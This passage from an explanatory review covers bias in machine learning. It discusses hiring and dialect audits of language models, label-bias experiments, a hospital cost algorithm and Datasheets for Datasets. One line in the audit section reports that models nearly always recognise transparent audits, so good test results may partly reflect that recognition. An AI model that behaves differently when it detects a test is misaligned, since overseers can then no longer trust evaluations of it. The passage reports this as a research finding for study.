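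None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 had favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues think that post-training first overcorrected the models' bias and later brought them closer to equal treatment, but they could not check this because they tested no base models.

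Other hiring tests have had different results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The men's estimates were higher on average for every model, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Much of the gap came from the study also describing the men with adjectives such as "decisive" and the women with ones such as "empathetic". When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played a senior expert.

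Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, doubt that such tests measure demographic effects well. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models could also nearly always recognise a transparent audit, so a good result on a name test may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

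Dialect affects language models' judgments much more than names do. Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026 for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about the people in 211 short biographies that differed only in the name. In another, they judged 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

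All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. When the difference was in dialect instead, all 19 were less likely to rate the AAVE writer as hireable, and the gap was about 30 points. The models were also 77 points less likely to rate the AAVE text as professional and 69 points less likely to rate its writer as educated. Sixteen of the 19 rated the writer as less intelligent, and 18 rated the text as more toxic.

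The name experiment shows little on its own, since only 116 of its 2,964 combinations of model, ethnic group and question had a statistically significant gap. The dialect gaps are far too large and consistent to be chance, but informality may explain part of them. Some of the features Törnberg used, such as "ain't" and a dropped final "g", also occur in other Americans' casual speech, so the models may have judged texts unprofessional because they were informal. Informality is a poorer explanation for the lower ratings of intelligence.

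Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the form of discrimination that is easiest to check. Anyone can swap the name "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the answers, but few people think to swap dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier research that found the same pattern. In that research, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt named the group and unfavourably when only the dialect indicated it.

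Newer models are not always less biased. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven models link a Dutch urban youth language with names typical of people from migrant families. All seven did, and larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so most strongly. But this is weaker evidence of prejudice, since a model can associate a way of speaking with a group without portraying either negatively.

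Some prejudice may also enter after pre-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten openly available models. Each version chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. In the Olmo family of models, the researchers traced the change to fine-tuning on example answers, which also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job. So a developer who had perfectly documented the web text used in pre-training could still miss a prejudice that came from the fine-tuning examples.

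Researchers and companies now also use these models to label text as toxic, professional or angry, and other systems can learn from the labels. The model then takes the place of the recruiters in case B. Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Whether an accurate record can be biased

A statistician could object that nothing is wrong with the file in case C. It is representative, its labels are correct, and estimates from it will be right on average. On this view, anyone who calls the file biased is saying that the girls should have had better schools, which is a moral judgement that does not follow from the data. Calling it biased may also lead people to tamper with useful facts. A ministry that wants to know how much bad schooling has held women back needs the original 35% figure, and could not find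 this out from a file "corrected" to 50%.

Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this. They call societal bias a non-statistical notion and say it may have no technical solution. In their view, the harm arises when someone uses the record to build a policy that works against its own goals. On this account, the employer can have a problem with bias even though the ministry, holding the same file, does not.

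The usual reply to the objection is that using the record unchanged is also a moral judgement. For example, suppose the employer in case C cannot observe suitability directly and relies on a short test that 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people pass. It hires anyone with at least a 75% chance of being suitable. Of the 800 men, 320 suitable and 80 unsuitable ones pass, so a man who passes has an 80% chance of being suitable. Of the 200 women, 56 suitable and 26 unsuitable ones pass, so a woman who passes has a 68% chance. A model that knows each applicant's sex, or can guess it from a proxy feature, will recommend every man who passed and none of the women. An employer that follows these recommendations will reject 56 suitable women who passed the test, even though the model's probabilities are all correct.

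A model without that information would give everyone who passed the same 78% chance, and the employer would hire them all. About 32% of the women hired would be unsuitable, compared with 20% of the men. The first policy makes suitable women bear the effects of the region's bad schools, while the second shifts part of that burden to the employer in the form of hiring mistakes. Nothing in the file shows which policy is fairer, and leaving the data alone amounts to choosing the first.

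Lawmakers already restrict the use of some accurate data. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The bankruptcy still happened, but it is removed mainly to limit how long lenders can hold it against someone.

This reply shows that the employer cannot avoid a moral choice, but not which accurate facts it should disregard. People who blame the schools for the gap in case C will want the employer to ignore it. Others may think that the women freely chose to study other subjects, and see no reason why the employer should bear the cost of ignoring the gap. The 1,000 records cannot show which explanation is right, because they would be the same under both.

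## Whether more balanced data removes inherited prejudice

Prejudice and real differences can leave identical records, as in the hiring example, so nobody can be sure what is wrong with an ordinary dataset. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known fault to a dataset themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* to compare a shortage of examples with biased labels. They concluded that researchers overemphasise shortages in training data and that biased labels do more harm.

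### An experiment with deliberate damage

The team used seven datasets that are popular in research on fairness. Five are tables:

- Adult: US census records, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000
- Folktables: a US Census Bureau survey, for predicting employment
- German: bank records, for predicting credit risk
- Compas: court records, for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years
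- Crime: figures on American communities, for predicting whether violent crime is low

The other two datasets contain medical images. One has chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the other, Fitzpatrick17k, has photographs of skin conditions. In each dataset, the team compared a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one. They used Adult twice, once for gender and once for marital status, which made eight tests.

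They first set aside a random part of each dataset for testing, usually 10%, and left it unchanged. They then biased the rest in one of two ways. To create a shortage, they removed a random share *u* of the disadvantaged group, keeping a share *r*, so *u* = 1 − *r* (one formula in the paper has the sign reversed). To create label bias, they changed a share *f* of the group's positive labels, such as "earns more than $50,000", to negative. They tried 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 for both *u* and *f*.

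Next they trained ordinary models on the damaged data, without giving them the protected attribute, and tested them on the untouched data. They repeated each test ten times. Their main measure was the equal opportunity gap, the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. With the undamaged Adult data, for example, the model identified 61% of the high-earning men and 53% of the high-earning women, a gap of 0.08.

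The team also measured proxy strength, which is how well another model could guess the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The gaps below are for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, no damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
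|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
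| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight tests, from 0.08 to 0.21 for gender in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.06 in the NIH images. Flipping all the positive labels widened the gap significantly in six of the eight tests, and the gap reached 0.55 for gender in Adult and 0.48 in the NIH images.

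Flipping all of the women's positive labels is more severe than removing women from the training data, because it teaches the model that no woman earns more than $50,000, while removal leaves the model with no information about women. But in Adult, flipping even a fifth of those labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman.

Removal probably had so little effect because education and working hours predict a high income in roughly the same way for men and women, so a model can learn much of the pattern from men. This may not hold for face classifiers, because the groups look different, so we can infer little from the experiment about the errors in *Gender Shades*. In the closest test, which used the skin photographs, removing everyone with very dark skin raised the gap from 0.09 to 0.11, a change within the noise.

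The effect also depended on the type of model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, removing 80% of the women from Adult raised the gap only from 0.10 to 0.12, but removing all of them raised it to 0.30. Including some women therefore mattered much more than including a representative number.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result on artificial data, where removing members of a group at random affected fairness only in extreme cases. But prejudice seldom excludes people at random, as both studies did. If a bank lent to immigrants only when they had a rich guarantor, its loan records would lack the many immigrants who would have repaid without one. The records would misrepresent immigrants even if they included thousands of them.

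### Why proxy features make biased labels worse

Flipped labels did the most harm where proxy features were strongest. With all the positive labels flipped, the four tests with a proxy strength above 0.9 had the largest gaps. In Compas and Folktables, where proxy strength was below 0.7, the gap did not change significantly.

Data with equal numbers of men and women can still carry prejudice in its labels. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified and all deserve a positive label, but someone changes 20 of the women's labels to negative. If the other inputs reveal gender perfectly, the best-fitting model gives men a 100% chance of a positive label and women 80%. If nothing reveals gender, it gives everyone 90%. Weak proxies for gender spread the error over both groups but do not remove it.

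The Compas results show that a small gap between groups can be misleading. The team flipped every positive label, meaning that the defendant did not reoffend, among African American defendants. The share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified then fell from 68% to 7% among African Americans, and from 85% to 22% among White defendants. The gap narrowed slightly, but the model now missed most non-reoffenders in both groups. Another type of model identified no non-reoffenders in either group, so its gap was zero.

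Removing strong proxies can help. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely related to gender from the Adult dataset one at a time, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap. They include proxy strength in their proposed Data Bias Profile, a numerical summary of a dataset's faults.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why an extra input can make predictions worse when the label is biased. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but anyone who reads its score as a prediction of crime will be misled.

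One proposed rule is to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is related to the recorded label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. The rule is hard to apply because developers can rarely observe the true outcome. For example, they have to make assumptions about how policing works to decide whether to include neighbourhood as an input.

### Whether to leave a group out

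Ceccon and colleagues also write that if 20% of a disadvantaged group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data may be better for it. Doing so gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight tests.

The evidence for this claim is weak, because in five of those six tests the difference was smaller than one standard deviation. For gender in Adult, leaving women out reduced the gap by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The clear exception was marital status in Adult, where leaving out unmarried people reduced the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But that gap also narrowed when the labels were intact. About 45% of the married people in Adult earned more than $50,000, compared with only 7% of the unmarried people, so a model trained without unmarried people probably cannot learn to associate being unmarried with a lower income.

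The team urges developers not to treat these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. It recommends using scarce, high-quality data about a disadvantaged group mainly for testing, because without such data a developer cannot find out whether a model fails the group.

The experiment is also limited by its artificial label flips, which fall at random on people with positive labels. Real prejudice may fall mainly on some members of a group, such as mothers or graduates of women's colleges, and a model could learn to penalise the features that identify them.

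The test data are "unbiased" only in the sense that the team did not damage them. They are random samples of the original datasets and keep any prejudice those contained. In Compas, for example, rearrest stands in for reoffending, so differences in policing affect the test labels as well as the training labels. Most of the datasets are tables, and none consists of text. The results support correcting labels before balancing group sizes in loan or hiring data, but they are weak evidence about chatbots.

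### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Stronger evidence about real labels comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that health systems used to select patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year rather than their health needs. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

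The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, doctors' attitudes and Black patients' distrust of the health system. Because the score was based on predicted costs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

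To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and the same inputs, which did not include race. They changed only what each model predicted, then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
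|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but this group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which matters if the programme's main purpose is to save money. The larger increase in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill.

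The software's maker then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, with the same sample and inputs, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Neither the researchers nor the company had added Black patients to the data, so they did not test whether doing so would help. It probably would not have helped much, because more records would have improved the cost predictions for Black patients, which were already good. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the problem with 1,024 patients balanced by race, and its remedy is still to choose a better label.

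This remedy requires a better label, which hospitals have because they record diagnoses. But a diagnosis is still a proxy for illness. Suresh and Guttag point out that discrimination can leave illness undiagnosed more often in some groups, so a count of diagnosed chronic conditions may still understate how ill Black patients are.

A developer who has only the cost label may still be able to choose the inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

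### Sampling that departs from the world as it is

Suresh and Guttag concede that deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling certain people may help against historical bias by keeping the dataset from reflecting an unjust state of affairs.

In the hiring file, poor schooling had left only 70 of the 200 women suitable. The employer could count each suitable woman about 1.86 times, giving the 70 suitable women the same total weight as the 130 unsuitable ones. A model trained on this reweighted file would learn that half of all women are suitable. Its estimate for women who passed the employer's test would rise from 68% to 80%, above the employer's 75% bar, so the employer would hire them, although only 68% of them would still be suitable. Over-sampling here builds into the data the employer's decision to bear some of the harm done by the bad schools, and does not correct any error.

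Over-sampling is a cruder remedy when the labels themselves reflect prejudice. Giving extra weight to the women whom recruiters accepted can restore the right overall acceptance rate, but the suitable women whom recruiters rejected are still labelled unsuitable. For this problem, Suresh and Guttag suggest changing how people measure or label instead.

Over-sampling has reduced bias in small language models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, making the training text about 59% longer. The resulting models learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and they showed clearly less bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the content of the added sentences, not their number.

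*CLIP the Bias* (2024) found that balancing data has limits in models that link images with text. Fine-tuning worked well against biases in how often a group appears, but less well against biases in what the group appears with, such as particular jobs. Balancing the data also tended to improve image classification, but could make the models worse at finding the right image for a text, or vice versa.

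### What would settle the matter for large language models

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models that differed only in their pre-training text. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, where 50% means no preference. Removing text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions. On one benchmark, a model trained on a mixture of two text collections scored 63.49%, further from 50% than models trained on either collection alone (60.97% and 61.92%). Changing the mix of sources is therefore an unreliable way to reduce bias.

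They also followed models through training. In one model, most of the stereotyped preferences appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, as it was acquiring basic language ability. The preferences tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This correlation is what we would expect if models inherit prejudice from text, but it does not establish that they do.

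*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether changing the training data changes a model's bias. The researchers repeated a short stretch of training from early versions of two language models, after swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned professions for which the model had shown bias. The models then had to identify which of two people, such as a developer and a designer, "he" or "she" referred to. Both models relied less on stereotypes after training on the edited text than after training on the original. The experiment covered only a small part of pre-training, and the paper does not claim to have found the only cause of the bias.

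A decisive experiment would train several otherwise identical models from scratch and vary only what the developers added to the original text:

- nothing
- much more text by and about a group, gathered in the same way as the rest
- the same amount of text about the group, but written or edited to counter prejudiced portrayals
- the same amount of unrelated text, to allow for the effect of volume

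The sampling view would be right about language models if ordinary text about the group reduced prejudice as much as the edited text did. But if only the edited text reduced it, a shortage of text about the group could not be the main cause of the prejudice.

The developers would have to train each version several times, because chance strongly affects some results. Yahia and colleagues found that scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points among ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The developers would also need to combine each version with different fine-tuning data to find out which stage of training a prejudice came from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of design to study cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than prejudices against groups.

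The choice of test would matter too. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed stereotyped preferences only slightly, whereas hiring tests with applicants' names suggest that newer chatbots no longer favour White candidates. Both findings could be true, since *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a user's race and gender affected a model's internal estimate of their expertise but had little effect on its answers. The tests should therefore examine a model's internal workings as well as its decisions, and include dialects as well as names.

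None of these studies makes the full comparison. The largest model Yahia and colleagues examined had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training even one much larger model from scratch is too expensive for most university researchers. Companies that could afford the experiment would also need to know what their existing training text contains.

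## The case for datasheets written by dataset creators

Developers often train models on data that other people gathered, so they may not know whom the data leave out or how the labels were chosen. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) propose that the creators of every dataset answer a set of questions about it and release the answers with the data. They pointed out that machine learning had no standard way of documenting datasets, although database researchers had studied the origins of data extensively. Gebru and her six colleagues, including Kate Crawford, posted a draft in March 2018, revised the questions over about two years, and published the final version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

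### The analogy with electronic components

The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component. In a January 2020 revision of their paper, Gebru and colleagues reprinted one for a range of small capacitors, parts that store electric charge. According to the manufacturer, the capacitors work between −40°C and 85°C, and their capacitance can differ from the marked value by up to 20%. After 2,000 hours at their rated voltage and 85°C, it should have changed by no more than 20%. An engineer designing a circuit that will run above 85°C can rule them out without buying one.

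Real capacitors differ from the ideal in various ways, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit may make another fail. The manufacturer cannot foresee every circuit, so it describes the part and lets the engineer choose. Dataset creators similarly cannot foresee every use of their data. Photographs taken mostly in the United States may be adequate for an app sold only there, but a developer in Hyderabad needs to know where they came from.

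The analogy is weaker for measurement. Manufacturers test components under standard conditions, and almost 20,000 experts contribute to the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets such standards. Machine learning had no equivalent, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets to verify or prove what a dataset contains. A capacitor also has a correct value, the one marked on it, whereas people who agree on every fact in the hiring example may still disagree about what a model should learn from it.

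The 2020 revision also has a comparison with medicine, which the published version omits. Clinical trials with too little diversity led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some age, sex and racial groups. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to make trial results available separately for each group. This comparison is closer to the problem of bias than the one with capacitors, but it supports testing the trained model on each group at least as much as it supports documenting the training data.

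### Two audiences, and the argument against automation

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to reflect on their assumptions and on the harm a dataset might do, and users to know enough to choose suitable data and avoid misusing it. They think datasheets may also help policymakers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains. Researchers who cannot access a dataset might use its datasheet to build a similar one.

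Reflection is most useful before the data exist, so creators should read the questions about a dataset's contents and collection before they gather anything, and answer them afterwards. An employer that read the questions before compiling its hiring records would see that it would have to describe how many women the records include and where the recruiters' verdicts came from. It could then look for more women to include, or keep the material the recruiters judged so that others could check the verdicts later.

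Gebru and colleagues do not want anyone to automate datasheets. They write that automation would be convenient but would defeat the aim of making creators reflect. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), other researchers describe a system that prompts a language model to write similar documents.

The argument against automation is persuasive for only some datasheet questions. A script can count the women in a file with less risk of error than a researcher, who learns nothing more by entering the number by hand. But counting cannot identify the ways a dataset might lead to unfair treatment. A language model could write a plausible paragraph about them, and the creators could attach it without having thought about the matter. Users may not mind who wrote an answer as long as it is right, so the objection to automation depends mainly on how creators benefit from answering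 the questions themselves.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) keeps the emphasis on discussion. It has teams talk through questions about each stage of a dataset's life and ask the people the dataset affects what careful practice would mean to them. It also warns that taking "no position" on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking a position.

### The seven groups of questions

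The published list has 57 questions, counting the "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. The groups roughly follow the life of a dataset, and creators can skip questions that do not apply. Some answers can expose sampling skew and others historical prejudice:

| Group | Questions | What creators describe | Possible signs of sampling skew | Possible signs of historical prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
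| Motivation | 4 | Purpose, makers, funders | The task and population the makers had in mind | Whose interests the dataset served |
| Composition | 16 | Contents, labels, errors, sensitive material | Whether the sample is representative; the size of each subgroup | What the label records; offensive material |
| Collection | 12 | Methods, workers and pay, dates, consent | How the makers chose the sample | When people created the material; whether facts were observed, reported or inferred |
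| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | Changes to the raw data | Which records the makers removed | How they assigned labels; whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | 6 | Past, possible and unsuitable uses | Risk of worse service for some groups | Risk of stereotyping or other unfair treatment |
| Distribution | 7 | Access, licences, legal restrictions | Little | Little |
| Maintenance | 8 | Contacts, corrections, updates, old versions | Whether the makers will add records | Whether they will correct labels |

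The questions about sampling are more demanding. Creators must say whether the dataset is a sample, what larger set it came from and whether it represents that set. They must also explain how they checked that it is representative, or why it isn't. They also report how many people belong to each subgroup the dataset identifies. A lender that did this for the loan file would have to disclose that only 6 of its 600 training records belonged to farm workers.

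Dataset creators can truthfully report that a sample represents the larger set it was drawn from and still mislead, because that set may differ from the people a system will serve. A random sample of a bank's past borrowers represents those borrowers, but not the cash users another lender hopes to reach. Dataset users have to compare the two groups themselves, which they can do only if the creators have described the larger set clearly.

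### Why the questions about prejudice need a knowledgeable writer

Suppose the employer in the hiring example answers the question about labels. It would write that company recruiters read each application and labeled the applicant "suitable" or "unsuitable". The answer would be the same for all three possible histories of the file. To distinguish between those histories, the writer would have to know how the recruiters had behaved in the past or what the girls' schools had taught.

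The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost raises the same difficulty. Its makers could have truthfully written that the label was each patient's medical costs in the following year. That description would not have revealed that Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, but a reader who knew about unequal access to care might have seen the danger at once. Either the writer or the reader can supply the necessary knowledge, and a datasheet helps a knowledgeable reader by stating plainly what the label is. If neither has that knowledge, neither will see anything wrong with the answer.

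Dates work in the same way. Creators say when the material was produced and when they collected it, since the two can differ, as in the datasheet question's example of a recent crawl of old news articles. The description "American books from 1910" would alert a historian to what those books said about Asian people, while another reader might expect only old-fashioned spelling.

The question about keeping the raw data is important because raw data allows others to check the original judgments. If the employer kept the original applications, a second group of people could judge them without seeing the applicants' names. If their verdicts on women differed greatly from the original ones, that would point to prejudice.

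Only the group of questions on uses deals with unfair treatment directly. Creators say whether anything about the data or how they produced it could lead a future user to treat people unfairly, for instance by stereotyping them or serving some groups worse. If so, they describe the problem and anything a user could do about it. Creators who answer no do not have to explain why, although they do for the question about representative samples.

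*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), for example, includes a datasheet for a set of faces that could also serve as training data for reducing bias in face recognition. The whole answer to the question about unfair treatment and other harms is "No." This may be defensible, since researchers who study bias may have chosen the faces with care. But a reader cannot tell whether they considered particular harms and ruled them out or just moved on to the next question.

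A similar contrast appears in a trial datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for a well-known collection of film reviews, which researchers use to train software to tell positive text from negative. They called the collection "a highly biased sample" of emotional writing, because every text was an English film review from one internet newsgroup. Asked whether it unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged any social group, they answered "Unknown". They could describe the sampling from the collection's existing documentation, but someone would have had to examine how the reviewers wrote about people to answer the question about social groups.

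The list also has no question specifically about the background of the people who labelled the data, though creators do say who took part in collecting it and what those people were paid. The 2020 revision, crediting Bender and Friedman, acknowledges that for language data it may help to record the labellers' native language or socioeconomic status.

### A datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

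The other dataset in the first trials was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. Researchers use it to test software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Gebru and colleagues chose both datasets largely because their creators had documented them so well.

Even so, they had to answer "Unknown" to several questions, including who had collected the photographs and over what period. They could establish that the photographs came from news articles on the web, that a program called the Viola-Jones detector found the faces, and that an operator took each person's name from the caption. A face that the detector missed could not enter the dataset. Gebru and colleagues noted that the detector might make more errors with some races, ages or genders, and that the articles might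 cover some kinds of people more than others, but they did not measure either effect.

LFW came with no demographic information, so its demographic figures come from a 2014 technical report by two researchers at Michigan State University. According to the report, the dataset was 77.5% male and 22.5% female, and 83.5% White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Only 1.57% of it was aged 20 or under.

The datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The first must be right, because 1,680 people appear in two or more photographs and 4,069 in only one, which adds up to 5,749. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), the original report on the dataset, also gives 5,749.

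The datasheet gives the share of women as 22.5%, but Afifi and Abdelhamed (2017), in *AFIF4*, a paper on gender classification, counted 4,272 men and 1,477 women, which makes women 25.7% of the people. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure is a share of photographs. If so, about 2,977 photographs show women, an average of 2.0 per woman, compared with 2.4 per man. The datasheet's table labels the figure as a percentage of "subjects", but its text refers to the distribution of images. The difference is small, but a user who wants to know how many different women a program has been tested on needs the count of people.

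The racial figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The White, Black and Asian shares add up to exactly 100%, so the researchers must have put everyone else into one of these categories or left them out. The labels probably also reflect strangers' impressions. In *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), which grew out of the 2014 report, Han, Jain and colleagues used crowdsourcing, in which many people online do small tasks, to get the age, gender and race labels for an extended version of LFW.

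Gebru and colleagues wrote that most of the dataset consisted of White males, and their figures support this. Even if every woman in the dataset were White, White men would make up 61% of it. The datasheet lists race and gender separately, so readers can't work out the number of Black women from it. If the proportion of women were the same among Black people as in the whole dataset, Black women would account for about 1.9% of the photographs, or roughly 250. As with the benchmarks used before *Gender Shades*, errors on so small a group would hardly affect a program's overall score. A creator who reports only one characteristic at a time can therefore leave out the most important figure, in this case the number of Black women.

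The datasheet still improved on the original report. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged that their collection had biases, but their examples were lighting and the angle of the face. They also described it as having "a broad distribution of people from different parts of the world", in contrast to an older dataset with mostly White faces. Answering a direct question about subgroups would at least have shown them that they had no figures to support this claim.

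More than a decade later, the makers added a disclaimer to the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page saying that the dataset has relatively few women, very few children and no babies, and that many ethnicities have very little representation or none. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, from November 2020, dates the addition to 2019. The datasheet was public by then, but there is no evidence that it prompted the change.

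Neither document explains why the dataset has so few women. LFW may represent news photographs accurately, in which case the shortage could reflect men's dominance of political office and professional sport, editors' choices about whom to picture, or both. Separating these causes would require knowing when the articles were published and how newspapers worked at the time, but Gebru and colleagues could not find out the dates.

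Their answer about harm is the weakest in the datasheet. They wrote that there was "minimal risk for harm" because the photographs were already public. This addresses the privacy of the people in the photographs, but not the harm to people whom a face recognition system might misidentify after developers had tested it mainly on White men. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the answer. The question was whether the dataset could expose people to harm, and "people" is easy to read as only those in the dataset.

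### What two years of trials changed

After the trials on LFW and the film reviews, Gebru and colleagues gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. They helped some teams write datasheets and noted where the questions failed to get useful answers. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policymakers commented on the public draft, and a team of lawyers reviewed the wording.

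Work with the product teams led them to reword questions that invited a yes or a no. In the trial version, for example, they asked only whether the software used to process the data was available, and their answer for the film reviews was "No." In the published version, creators who answer yes must provide a link. Many other questions now include a request for details "if so". People who answer yes therefore have to say more, but anyone can still answer no without explanation, as the 2021 face datasheet shows.

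Gebru and colleagues also removed a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid these questions when they were grouped together, and were more likely to answer them alongside other questions about the relevant stage of the work. Consent, for instance, moved to the section on collection. This is a practical lesson, since they do not report how many teams they observed or how much the answers improved.

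On the lawyers' advice, "Datasheets for Datasets" replaced its questions about legal compliance with questions about facts. The trial version had asked whether a dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The answer for LFW was no, because nobody had asked the people in it for their consent. That was a doubtful legal judgement, since consent is only one of several grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. Creators now say whether they notified people, how they asked for consent, whether people gave it and whether they can withdraw it. A lawyer can then judge compliance, and creators do not have to declare in writing that they broke the law.

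These changes probably made people more willing to answer, but they also made the questions about prejudice less direct. Creators now say whether something about a dataset might lead to unfair treatment in future uses, rather than whether the dataset itself "unfairly advantage[s] or disadvantage[s] a particular social group". This shifts attention from the data to the people who will use them.

The published list also lacks a question from the trial version about whether the finished dataset had achieved its original purpose and, if not, what its limitations were. The answer to that question was the most candid part of the LFW datasheet and included the remarks on White males, the face detector and the news articles. The new section on uses partly overlaps with the old question, but creators who foresee no unfair uses could leave such facts out.

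### Limits that the proposal's authors acknowledge

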